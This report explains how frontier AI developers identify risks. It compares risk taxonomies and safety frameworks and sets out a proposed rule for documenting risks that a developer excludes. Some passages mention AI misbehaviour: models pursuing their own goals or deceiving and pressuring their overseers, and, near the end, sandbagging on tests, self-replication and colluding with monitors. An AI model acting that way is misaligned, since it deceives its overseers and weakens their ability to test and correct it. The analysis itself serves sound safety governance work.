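# Identifying the Known Risks of Frontier AI: Taxonomies, Literature and the Documentation of Exclusions

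## What does it mean to identify the known risks of a frontier model?

Risk identification is the first stage of risk management, when an organisation decides which possible harms to examine. For frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, the developer mostly makes that decision. Researchers and public bodies have described many risks, from help with biological weapons to large-scale unlawful discrimination, and a developer will study only some of them closely.

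If a developer's policy leaves a risk off its list, the policy sets no threshold, test or safeguard for that risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, includes cybersecurity and gives it two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical must have safeguards even while it is still in development. In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also cited a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face as a reason for the pause.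 By contrast, the framework has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI removed that risk in the April 2025 revision, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and deals with it by other means.

### The stages of risk management

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk management for frontier AI into four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they adapted the scheme from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

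After identification comes analysis and evaluation. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it undertakes not to exceed. Campos and colleagues give the example of a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then translates the tolerance into two measurable thresholds, one for a signal of danger, such as the model's performance on a set of hacking tasks, and one for how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches the first threshold, the safeguards must meet the second. Treatment means putting the safeguards in place and monitoring them. Governance covers who is responsible for each risk, who makes decisions and who checks them.

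Each of these steps depends on the one before. Developers need a described risk to write a scenario, a scenario to choose a sensible signal to measure, and a signal to set a threshold. Mistakes in the later steps may come to light because a weak safeguard may fail a test. But an omitted risk produces no failed test, so a developer may never discover the omission from its own results.

### Known risks, unknown risks and risk models

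Campos and colleagues divide risk identification into three tasks. The developer classifies the known risks that apply to its model, using published research and taxonomies (organised classifications of risks). The developer also searches for unknown risks, mainly through open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without limiting themselves to predefined categories. Finally, it models the risks it has found, working out step by step how each could lead to harm.

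A known risk is one that somebody has already described in published research, a taxonomy or an official document, even if it is unlikely, poorly understood or disputed.

Campos and colleagues give an example that shows where the boundary between known and unknown risks lies, and that it moves. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and assumes the help would come from knowledge the model gained in training. Testing that knowledge would then seem to cover the danger. But a model that can take in very long texts could also help by using relevant material that a user gives it. The developer had identified the harm but not this route to it, which is the kind of gap open-ended testing is meant to find. Once researchers have published the route, it counts as known, and later developers can no longer claim that nobody had thought of it.

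A developer that lists a broad heading such as "biological weapons" may not have considered every known way of causing harm that falls under it. Leaving out a known risk is also a different sort of failure from missing an unknown one, because a developer can give reasons for omitting a danger that has already been described in print, and outsiders can ask for those reasons.

The third task, modelling, again narrows what developers examine. In nuclear power and aviation, engineers combine event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial event, with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to build similar chains of discrete, measurable steps, such as a language model helping a criminal group discover software vulnerabilities. Since no one can work through every chain, developers should prioritize the most severe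 and most probable, and document their methods, the experts involved and the scenarios they identified. Developers can therefore exclude a scenario at this stage while keeping its risk domain (the broad class of harm it belongs to) on the list.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve companies' policies and found that they tend to concentrate on predefined categories, such as cyberattack and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), without defining a process for detecting new threats. The choice of categories therefore matters more, because these policies contain little else that would catch risks outside them.

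### A rule for leaving a risk out

Campos and colleagues propose that developers should address the known risks in the literature, with the help of resources such as the AI Risk Repository, a large public collection of risks. Developers may exclude a risk only where there is "scientific agreement that the specific risk is negligible or unlikely to apply" to their model, and they should clearly justify and document any exclusion.

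Under this rule, a developer starts with the risks that others have published and must explain any it removes, so the burden of argument falls on whoever wants to leave a risk out. If the developer started with an empty list instead, a risk would stay out until someone inside the company argued for adding it, and nobody would have to explain the omission.

The word "specific" also means that the agreement has to concern each risk a company excludes. A company that excludes "societal risks" as a group has not met the rule.

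A developer may exclude a risk on two grounds, which call for different evidence. Showing that a risk is negligible requires evidence of how likely it is and how much harm it would do, while showing that it is unlikely to apply requires facts about the developer's own model. For example, a text-only model cannot itself generate a forged video, however harmful forged videos may be. The developer has to reassess this second kind of exclusion if the facts change, such as when the next version can produce video.

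The most demanding part of the rule is its standard of proof, scientific agreement. The private judgement of a company's staff would not meet this standard, even if it were correct. An absence of research would not meet it either, since scientists who have not studied a question have not agreed on an answer. The rule also does not mention several reasons that a company might find natural: that another team deals with the matter, that no good test exists, or that rival models are already just as dangerous.

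The last requirement is the written justification. The rule does not specify how many scientists must agree, who should judge whether they do, or what the record should contain. It is a proposal from researchers and binds nobody by itself. It is useful as a yardstick, and Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, based their criteria for scoring companies on the wider framework that includes it.

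### The Seoul commitments

Most of what outsiders know about companies' lists of risks comes from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they identify, assess and limit severe risks. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

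The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold.

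The commitments are much less specific about which risks companies should consider. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe", so each company decides for itself which risks count as severe. The signatories agreed to take account of emerging best practice in risk identification and to be open about how they carry out their commitments, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets. They did not agree to start from any particular taxonomy or to say which known risks they had considered and excluded, so a company can keep all its Seoul commitments without explaining its exclusions.

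The signatories all promised to address severe risks, but the risks they cover differ a good deal. By December 2025 four more companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.) Six of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung Electronics, were not in the count. Of the companies that were, G42, based in Abu Dhabi, covered biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. Google DeepMind covered CBRN, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated machine-learning research and misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, included child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

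### Where a list or an exclusion may appear

A safety framework applies to successive models until the company revises it, and the risk domains it lists determine which thresholds exist. Revisions can be frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, the ninth version in under three years. Because the risks a company leaves out may change between versions, any claim about them needs a date.

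A system card, also called a model card or model report, is released with a model and gives its test results. Anthropic publishes one with every model, and OpenAI publishes its findings under the Preparedness Framework with each frontier release. These documents show which risks the developer examined in each model. A risk that the developer did not examine does not appear unless the developer explains the omission.

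Anthropic introduced the periodic risk report, the newest of the three documents, in February 2026 and has committed to publishing one every three to six months, independently of model releases. Its first *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, and assesses safeguards as well as the models' abilities. Under the policy, each report must also document the criteria Anthropic uses to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. This requirement brings the risk report closer than the other two documents to the record that Campos and colleagues have in mind. Without a list of exclusions, though, readers may still have to work out which published risks the criteria ruled out.

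One company may also have more than one framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways and at scale. Someone who read only the *Preparedness Framework* would conclude that OpenAI had dropped the subject.

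### Three levels of exclusion

Saying that a company "excludes" a risk can therefore mean that the company left the risk out of its safety framework, out of the assessment of a particular model, or out of all its work.

Anthropic's framework excludes cyberattack. METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the company's policy covered in late 2025, but the rewritten 2026 policy sets capability thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its core threat models, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Anthropic still works on the problem, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cyber operations that the company disrupted, along with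 influence operations, surveillance and fraud. But without a threshold, the policy does not call for stated safeguards against cyberattack or require each risk report to address it.

An exclusion from a model's assessment is narrower. Sabotage by AI systems is one of the main subjects of Anthropic's February report, but the company did not examine all its models for it with equal care. In an appendix, it sorts the models into groups and explains that many pose low risk, more or less regardless of their alignment, because their capabilities or use are limited. For one group, models that Anthropic or its customers had adapted by further training, the entry on alignment is "Not evaluated". The risk remains in the framework, but Anthropic has set aside certain models for a published reason. That reason resembles the second ground in the rule of Campos and colleagues, that a risk is unlikely to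 apply, although it rests on the company's judgement and not on scientific agreement.

Exclusion from all company work is the most serious of the three and the hardest for outsiders to establish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, reports that many developers keep comprehensive risk policies alongside their frontier frameworks, and reserve the frameworks for risks that ordinary risk management may not handle adequately. This is plausible, though the Forum is an interested party. Because much of that other work is private, a risk missing from every published document may still be receiving attention inside the company. But a general assurance that other teams handle "other risks" does not establish that anyone is working on a particular one.

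It is not quite clear which of these levels the rule governs. Campos and colleagues write about excluding risks from the scope of a developer's "assessment" of a particular model. If a developer hands a risk to the team that enforces its usage policy, and that team bans the harmful use without measuring whether the model makes it easier, the developer has acted on the risk but has not assessed it. On the most natural reading, that is still an exclusion, and the developer should give a reason for it.

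## Which taxonomies and literature can a developer start from?

Researchers build a risk taxonomy by choosing a body of material, extracting the risks it describes, grouping similar ones and defining the groups. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which is designed for audits, reports that dozens of AI risk taxonomies now exist. These taxonomies differ in their source material and in what they count as one risk, so the taxonomy a developer starts from partly determines its list of risks.

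### What a taxonomy is made of

Some taxonomies draw on research papers, some on laws and company rules, and some on incidents. For example, Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents for their 2025 taxonomy of generative AI failures, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) summarises. Each kind of source limits what a taxonomy can include. One built from incidents cannot include harms that have not yet happened, and one built from rules leaves out anything that nobody has decided to regulate.

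The kind of thing a taxonomy lists matters as much as the material it draws on. Suppose a campaigner uses a chatbot to send thousands of voters false messages, each tailored to its reader's fears. A taxonomy of harms would list the deceived voters, while a taxonomy of hazards, meaning things that can lead to harm, would list the large volume of tailored falsehoods. A taxonomy of capabilities would list the model's skill at persuasion, and a taxonomy of causes would list a person acting on purpose after the model's release. A list of prohibited uses would include running an influence campaign.

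All five entries describe the same episode, but each requires different work. A capability requires a test of the model, a prohibited use requires a rule and someone to enforce it, and a harm requires evidence about the people affected. A developer that combines lists without noticing these differences may count one danger five times, or do only one of the five tasks and assume the danger has been dealt with.

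Many sources mix different ways of classifying risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) explains that existing frameworks classify risks by source, consequence, setting or the governance they require. IBM's AI risk atlas sorts risks by where they originate, such as training data or a model's output, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026).

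### Two early lists

In *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, sorted the risks into six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, covers only catastrophic risks.

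Two developers who each start from one of these well-cited papers could end up with very different lists of risks, because the papers have little in common. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) sorts the contents of both into 24 categories. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has entries in thirteen of them and the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and his co-authors in six, but they share only three: large-scale influence and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and the concentration of power. The overview's other three categories are competitive races, weak governance, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The taxonomy's other ten include discrimination, privacy and misinformation.

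### The AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, collected existing classifications in one place. Their searches produced 17,288 records. They used software to rank the records by likely relevance, screened 7,945, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. They later added 31 more that experts had recommended. The team copied the risk categories from each document word for word, with page numbers.

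The first version, in August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 documents. The fourth, released in December 2025 and described in a March 2026 revision of the paper, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents. These include both broad headings, such as "Privacy risks", and the narrower risks beneath them, and a risk gets another entry each time a new document mentions it, so there are fewer separate risks than entries.

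The team then built two classifications using best-fit framework synthesis. They took an existing taxonomy, sorted entries into it, changed the categories where entries did not fit, and repeated this until the categories were stable.

For the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks by the kind of harm or hazard, they began with the 2022 taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues. The entries that most often failed to fit concerned the safety and limitations of AI systems, attacks on the systems themselves, and competition or failures of governance. After revision, the taxonomy had seven domains:

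- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

These divide into the 24 subdomains used in the comparison above. The team could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries. The others lacked detail or did not meet its definition of a risk, so a developer that works only from the subdomains will not see them.

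The Causal Taxonomy started from a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option in each category for unclear or mixed cases. The documents attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. This imbalance matters to a frontier developer whose staff use powerful models before release, because most of the entries it collects will concern risks that arise after deployment.

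### Lists from governments and companies

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by Zeng and colleagues, draws its risks from policies instead of research. The team went line by line through eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sixteen company policies from nine developers. They grouped the risks by hand because language models might invent entries. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. For example, it groups OpenAI's ban on tailored legal, medical or financial advice without professional review with a similar ban in Google's rules for its Gemma models. Google's rules also mention accounting and government services, so those became separate entries.

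The company documents used in AIR 2024 are mainly acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do. Zeng and colleagues left out safety frameworks because they wanted prohibitions comparable with those in law. AIR 2024 is therefore a good source on misuse by customers but a weak one on dangers that arise without a customer breaking a rule.

It also shows that a longer list is not always safer. DeepSeek, the only company in the sample that served the European Union, the United States and China, had policies covering the most categories. But Zeng and colleagues judge that some entries in Chinese rules, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. A developer may have good reason to reject such an entry as a category of harm, and should record the reason.

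The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile for generative AI in 2024, as a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. Slattery and colleagues placed entries from the profile in all seven of their domains but only ten subdomains, with none under AI systems that pursue their own goals or under dangerous capabilities. On that reading, the profile is a better source for the everyday harms of generative AI than for loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system.

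The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, sorts risks into malicious use, system malfunctions and systemic risks. The report treats systemic risks as separate from malicious use, whereas the EU AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

China's framework comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's most influential AI standards body. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its application, and secondary effects. It pairs each class with technical countermeasures, and its appendices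 cover grading risks and managing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

In *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the Korean news site OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 gives agents and robots their own entries and lists supply cuts caused by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI. The export-control entry concerns China's access to technology more than the behaviour of any model, so a developer elsewhere could reasonably leave it out of a safety assessment.

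### Harmful manipulation in four sources

The list a developer starts from can affect which forms of a risk it considers. For example, the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues has no area called manipulation, but two of its six areas cover parts of that risk. The area on malicious uses includes people using language models to make disinformation more personal and convincing, or to impersonate somebody in a scam. The area on human-computer interaction includes somebody exploiting a user's trust in a humanlike chatbot. Slattery and colleagues found nothing in the taxonomy about a model that manipulates people for its own ends.

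AIR 2024 treats manipulation as something customers may not do. Slattery and colleagues placed its entries under large-scale influence and under fraud and targeted manipulation, but none under AI system safety. Zeng and colleagues measure a company's coverage by what its policy mentions, so a clause on manipulation is enough to count as covering it. They warn that this does not indicate the company's direct efforts.

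The AI Risk Repository covers manipulation in at least five subdomains. Two of these are disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A third is overreliance, since a person who depends on a chatbot is easier to exploit. A fourth is AI systems pursuing their own goals, since such a system might deceive or pressure the people overseeing it. The fifth, dangerous capabilities, includes persuasion as a skill, whoever uses it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an important source for that entry, includes manipulation among the abilities that could make a model dangerous.

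China's version 3.0 uses different language again. According to OhmyNews, it lists "cognitive warfare" and "information cocoons", the closed worlds that users and personalising algorithms create together. Nearby entries cover the loss of cultural diversity and illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. Unlike cognitive warfare, which implies a hostile actor, an information cocoon can form without anyone trying to manipulate people.

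Suppose a company bans political influence campaigns and closes the accounts of customers who run them. By the standard of AIR 2024, it has covered that form of manipulation. It has also acted on one of the repository's five subdomains, but it has learned nothing about how persuasive its model is. Another company might run experiments to test whether its model can change people's minds, but these would not show whether lonely users become dependent on the product or whether the model misleads its supervisors.

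The same problem affects comparisons of safety frameworks. The "harmful manipulation" that Google DeepMind covers and the "persuasion" that OpenAI removed may not be the same risk. A developer that claims to cover or exclude manipulation needs to define it or refer to a particular taxonomy entry.

### How far the taxonomies overlap

Slattery and colleagues have published the fullest measurement of gaps in coverage. They recorded which of the 24 subdomains each document addressed, and found a median of 8 and a range of 1 to 20. The broadest document now in the repository, a 2024 catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, omits four subdomains. When the repository first appeared, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) reported that even the most thorough framework missed about 30% of the risks found across the whole collection.

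The table gives their results for six of the sources described above. It uses the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the 2024 edition of the Chinese framework, which are the editions the repository includes.

| Source | Subdomains covered, of 24 | Examples of subdomains with no entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | 13 | Attacks on AI systems; AI pursuing its own goals |
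| Hendrycks and co-authors, 2023 | 6 | Unfair discrimination; loss of privacy |
| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | 10 | Fraud and targeted manipulation; AI pursuing its own goals |
| AIR 2024 | 11 | False or misleading information; AI pursuing its own goals |
| China's framework, version 1.0, 2024 | 15 | Concentration of power; environmental harm |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 11 | Toxic content; overreliance |

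Only two subdomains have entries from all six sources: influence at scale, and cyberattacks and weapons. Together, the sources cover 21 of the 24 subdomains. The three without entries are the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, and dangerous capabilities.

Most frontier safety frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities, but the six sources here omit them, partly because of how they classify risks. All six cover cyberattacks and weapons, but as things people might do with AI rather than abilities a model might have. Adding the paper by Shevlane and colleagues fills this gap, even though it covers only two subdomains. A short source that classifies risks differently can therefore add more than another long one that classifies them the same way.

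These figures are less exact than they look. One reviewer coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. The reviewers also put each risk in only its most relevant subdomain, even if it belonged in several. A document may therefore discuss a subject even though its cell for that subject is empty, and a single sentence may be enough to fill a cell.

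Newer uses of AI expose other gaps. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares fifteen categories of risk from AI agents at work with ten established classifications, including the repository. It concludes that the older classifications were not designed for the organisational and operational risks of workplace agents. The comparison was likely to favour the fifteen categories, since the researchers drew them up themselves. But the conclusion is consistent with Slattery and colleagues, who found that only 7% of documents discuss interactions between several AI systems.

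### What a taxonomy cannot tell a developer

The number of documents that mention a risk is a poor guide to how bad it is. In the repository, 63% of documents discuss unfair discrimination and 26% discuss dangerous capabilities. These figures reflect what writers have paid attention to, but imperfectly, because the documents are not independent. For example, three papers led by Weidinger and two editions of the International AI Safety Report are each counted separately. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which manages the repository, does not treat it as a ranking. It directs people to the repository to learn which risks exist, to a separate survey of experts to learn which matter most, and to an incident tracker for harms already reported.

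Taxonomies also provide little information about any particular model. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository does not capture likelihood, severity or the way risks interact. The entry for cyberattacks is the same for a small model that can barely write a working program and for one that can break into a defended network. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* adds that the repository does not show how to measure its risks. Unusually, AIR 2024 has a companion set of tests, AIR-Bench, but these follow the wording of policies, which may not suit a technical evaluation.

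A developer can use a taxonomy to show that a risk is known, but not to establish the scientific agreement that Campos and colleagues require for excluding a risk.

Entries also go out of date. The repository's fourth version includes only the 2024 version of China's framework, which is now two versions old, and covers the International AI Safety Report only up to 2025. AIR 2024 is based on company policies that have since changed, and Zeng and colleagues themselves noted that OpenAI's rules shifted from detailed categories to more general ones between 2023 and 2024.

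Finally, a developer inherits the exclusions of its sources. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that were not in English and those about a single type of risk, so their collection is largely missing the specialist literature on topics such as biological misuse. Zeng and colleagues did not analyse the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because they found them too general. World Internet Conference excludes military uses of AI, though it calls them an important part of the subject. These are sensible limits for a research project, and all three publications state them openly. But a developer that copies the resulting list without reading the method may not realise that it has excluded those risks too.

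### Combining sources without losing track of them

Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. The subdomains are too coarse for a frontier developer. A single one contains cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and all four kinds of CBRN weapon, so a company could tick it after testing only for hacking. The 1,725 entries are too detailed, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that even the 314 categories in AIR 2024 take considerable effort to apply. The developer has to make its own list, with a level of detail between these extremes.

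A developer should choose sources that differ in the material they draw on and in what they count as an entry: a broad collection of research, a list drawn from rules, a source on capabilities, and the latest government documents, including any list that legally binds it, such as the EU's list of systemic risks. For the most severe domains, it also needs the specialist papers that general collections leave out. It can then copy each entry word for word and record the document's title, version, date and page, much as Slattery and colleagues did.

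Removing duplicates is harder, because writers use the same name for different risks and different names for the same risk. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean a model leaking sensitive training data or a government watching its citizens. A developer can address this by rewriting every entry as a plain sentence that states who acts, whether on purpose, at what stage, by what means and with what harm. The Causal Taxonomy already supplies some of these details. The developer can merge entries that match on every point, but should usually keep them separate if they differ on even one, because they may need different safeguards. For instance, making a model more accurate reduces the false information it gives by mistake, but doesn't stop a propagandist from using it to mislead people.

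Software can help to find likely duplicates. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* scored each pair of its own categories for similarity in vocabulary and, using a language model, in meaning. On a scale where 1 marks the greatest overlap, the average was 0.01 for vocabulary and 0.24 for meaning. A developer could run both checks on its pooled list, but a person would still have to decide which entries are duplicates. Comparing vocabulary alone would miss entries that describe the same thing in different words, and comparing meaning would also flag distinct entries on the same subject.

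Many source entries will match a developer's own items only in part. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), which compares an international management standard, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, argues that a mapping can fail without anyone noticing if the documents differ in legal force, whom they govern or what they mean by risk. It therefore keeps the three judgements of risk side by side instead of merging them. A developer can similarly record whether a source's entry is the same as its own item, broader, narrower or only partly overlapping, and keep the original wording.

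Each link back to a source should give the entry's name, version and date as well as its number. In the paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud and targeted manipulation, but the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, swaps the two numbers. A company that wrote only "4.2: excluded" could therefore mislead a reader about whether it had dismissed scams or weapons. Some taxonomies, including IBM's and Eticas's, are available in machine-readable form, which makes such links easier to maintain. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* notes that many of the narrower ones exist only as text in a research paper, so somebody has to enter them by hand.

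For manipulation, this process might leave five items: people using a model to sway public opinion, people using it to deceive or exploit individuals, users becoming dependent on it, the model manipulating its overseers, and closed information environments that form without a manipulator. Persuasive ability would not need a separate item, because the company would measure it when assessing several of these. The company would link the Chinese entry on cognitive warfare to the item on public opinion as a partial match. If it later decided not to assess dependence, it would have to exclude that item by name, and a reader could look up the published entries behind it.

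## How do developers get from a long catalogue to a short list?

The AI Risk Repository has 1,725 entries, while the best-known developers' frameworks each cover two to five risk domains. Much of the gap exists because each domain requires work that no developer could do for hundreds of risks. For every domain in its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI sets capability thresholds and maintains a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. It tests every model that the framework covers and reports the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that recommends safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, staff must write a second report on whether the safeguards are good enough, and at the Critical level the company may have to halt development.

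### The industry's case for short lists

The industry sets out its reasoning in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). When it appeared in June 2025, the Forum's members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum argues that treating the most severe risks separately, in an extra layer on top of ordinary risk policies, lets a company spend its effort in proportion to what is at stake. According to the Forum, frameworks are most valuable for risks with four features:

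- Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible. For example, it might enable people with little skill to build chemical weapons that previously only well-resourced states could build.
- Severity and scale: the result could be severe harm to many people, or economic damage of tens of billions of dollars.
- Credibility: there is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
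- Velocity and irreversibility: the harm could arrive at once or be impossible to undo, leaving developers too little warning to respond.

The Forum adds that countries generally acknowledge these dangers, whereas culture may shape how people see other risks of AI. This agreement is a reason to include weapons, but it does not explain why frameworks omit other risks. Most leave out influence at scale, even though all six taxonomies compared earlier, one of them Chinese, cover it along with cyberattacks and weapons.

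The Forum does not say how many of the four features a risk must have to qualify. It recommends using them to judge newly discovered risks, but companies had chosen most of their domains before the Forum wrote the features down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, already tracked cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. The features may therefore be partly a justification for choices companies had already made.

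### Threat modelling and expert advice

Developers borrowed threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work out how a model might help to cause it. They can also start with a model capability and project how people might misuse it or how it might cause harm by accident. After preliminary research and conversations with experts, they choose the possibilities that deserve a closer look. They may then forecast when a capability will arrive, survey specialists, hold workshops, study how earlier technologies caused harm, or run tabletop exercises in which participants act out a scenario.

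Developers narrow each scenario until it specifies an actor, a task and the help a model would give. Meta's framework, which METR quotes, divides chemical and biological risks into three outcomes. One is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Small groups would need the scientific and practical ability to do complex biological and chemical work, and to carry out difficult laboratory procedures consistently. Meta's staff can then look for model capabilities that would supply what such a group lacks. Google DeepMind similarly traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one.

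Threat modelling works best for risks that involve an adversary. The Forum defines it in terms of "threat actors" and notes that frontier frameworks pay more attention to misuse than risk management in aviation does. Analysts can list the steps a terrorist would take towards a goal, but nobody plans the harm when a recruitment model turns down qualified women or when lonely users come to depend on a chatbot. Analysts could trace those harms by other means, such as engineers' fault trees, but they may miss them if they begin by looking for an attacker.

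The choice of experts can narrow the list in the same way. The Forum's examples of workshop specialists come from biosecurity and cybersecurity. These specialists can judge whether a scenario in their own field is realistic, but they are less likely to raise a danger from another field. The Forum reports that some developers also consult experts from outside the fields their frameworks cover and study how people use models after release.

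### OpenAI's five tests

In April 2025, OpenAI published explicit tests for choosing domains. It credits Meta's framework for some of them. Since both companies belong to the Forum, the likeness between OpenAI's tests and the Forum's four features does not show that separate groups reached the same view independently. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category, with thresholds and regular testing, if it creates a risk that passes all five:

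- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to severe harm.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of the comparison.
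- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately once the outcome occurs, or no feasible measure can then prevent it.

OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It chose this high bar so that the worst risks would receive enough attention.

Other documents set different thresholds. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Forum cites, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $40 billion and killed nobody would be far above that threshold but well below the one in the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic gives no general figure. Its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in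 its ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, so outsiders cannot calculate whether a particular harm would qualify.

Because a risk has to pass all five of OpenAI's tests to become a Tracked Category, one doubtful judgement is enough to keep it out, and any extra test can only shorten the list. If staff are 80% likely to pass a borderline risk on each test, and each judgement is independent, the risk has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five. Real judgements are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

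OpenAI also has a second tier, the Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the tests but could still contribute to severe harm. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others would do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. In April 2025 there were five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction
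- sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies and sustains itself
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving or colluding with the systems that monitor it
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

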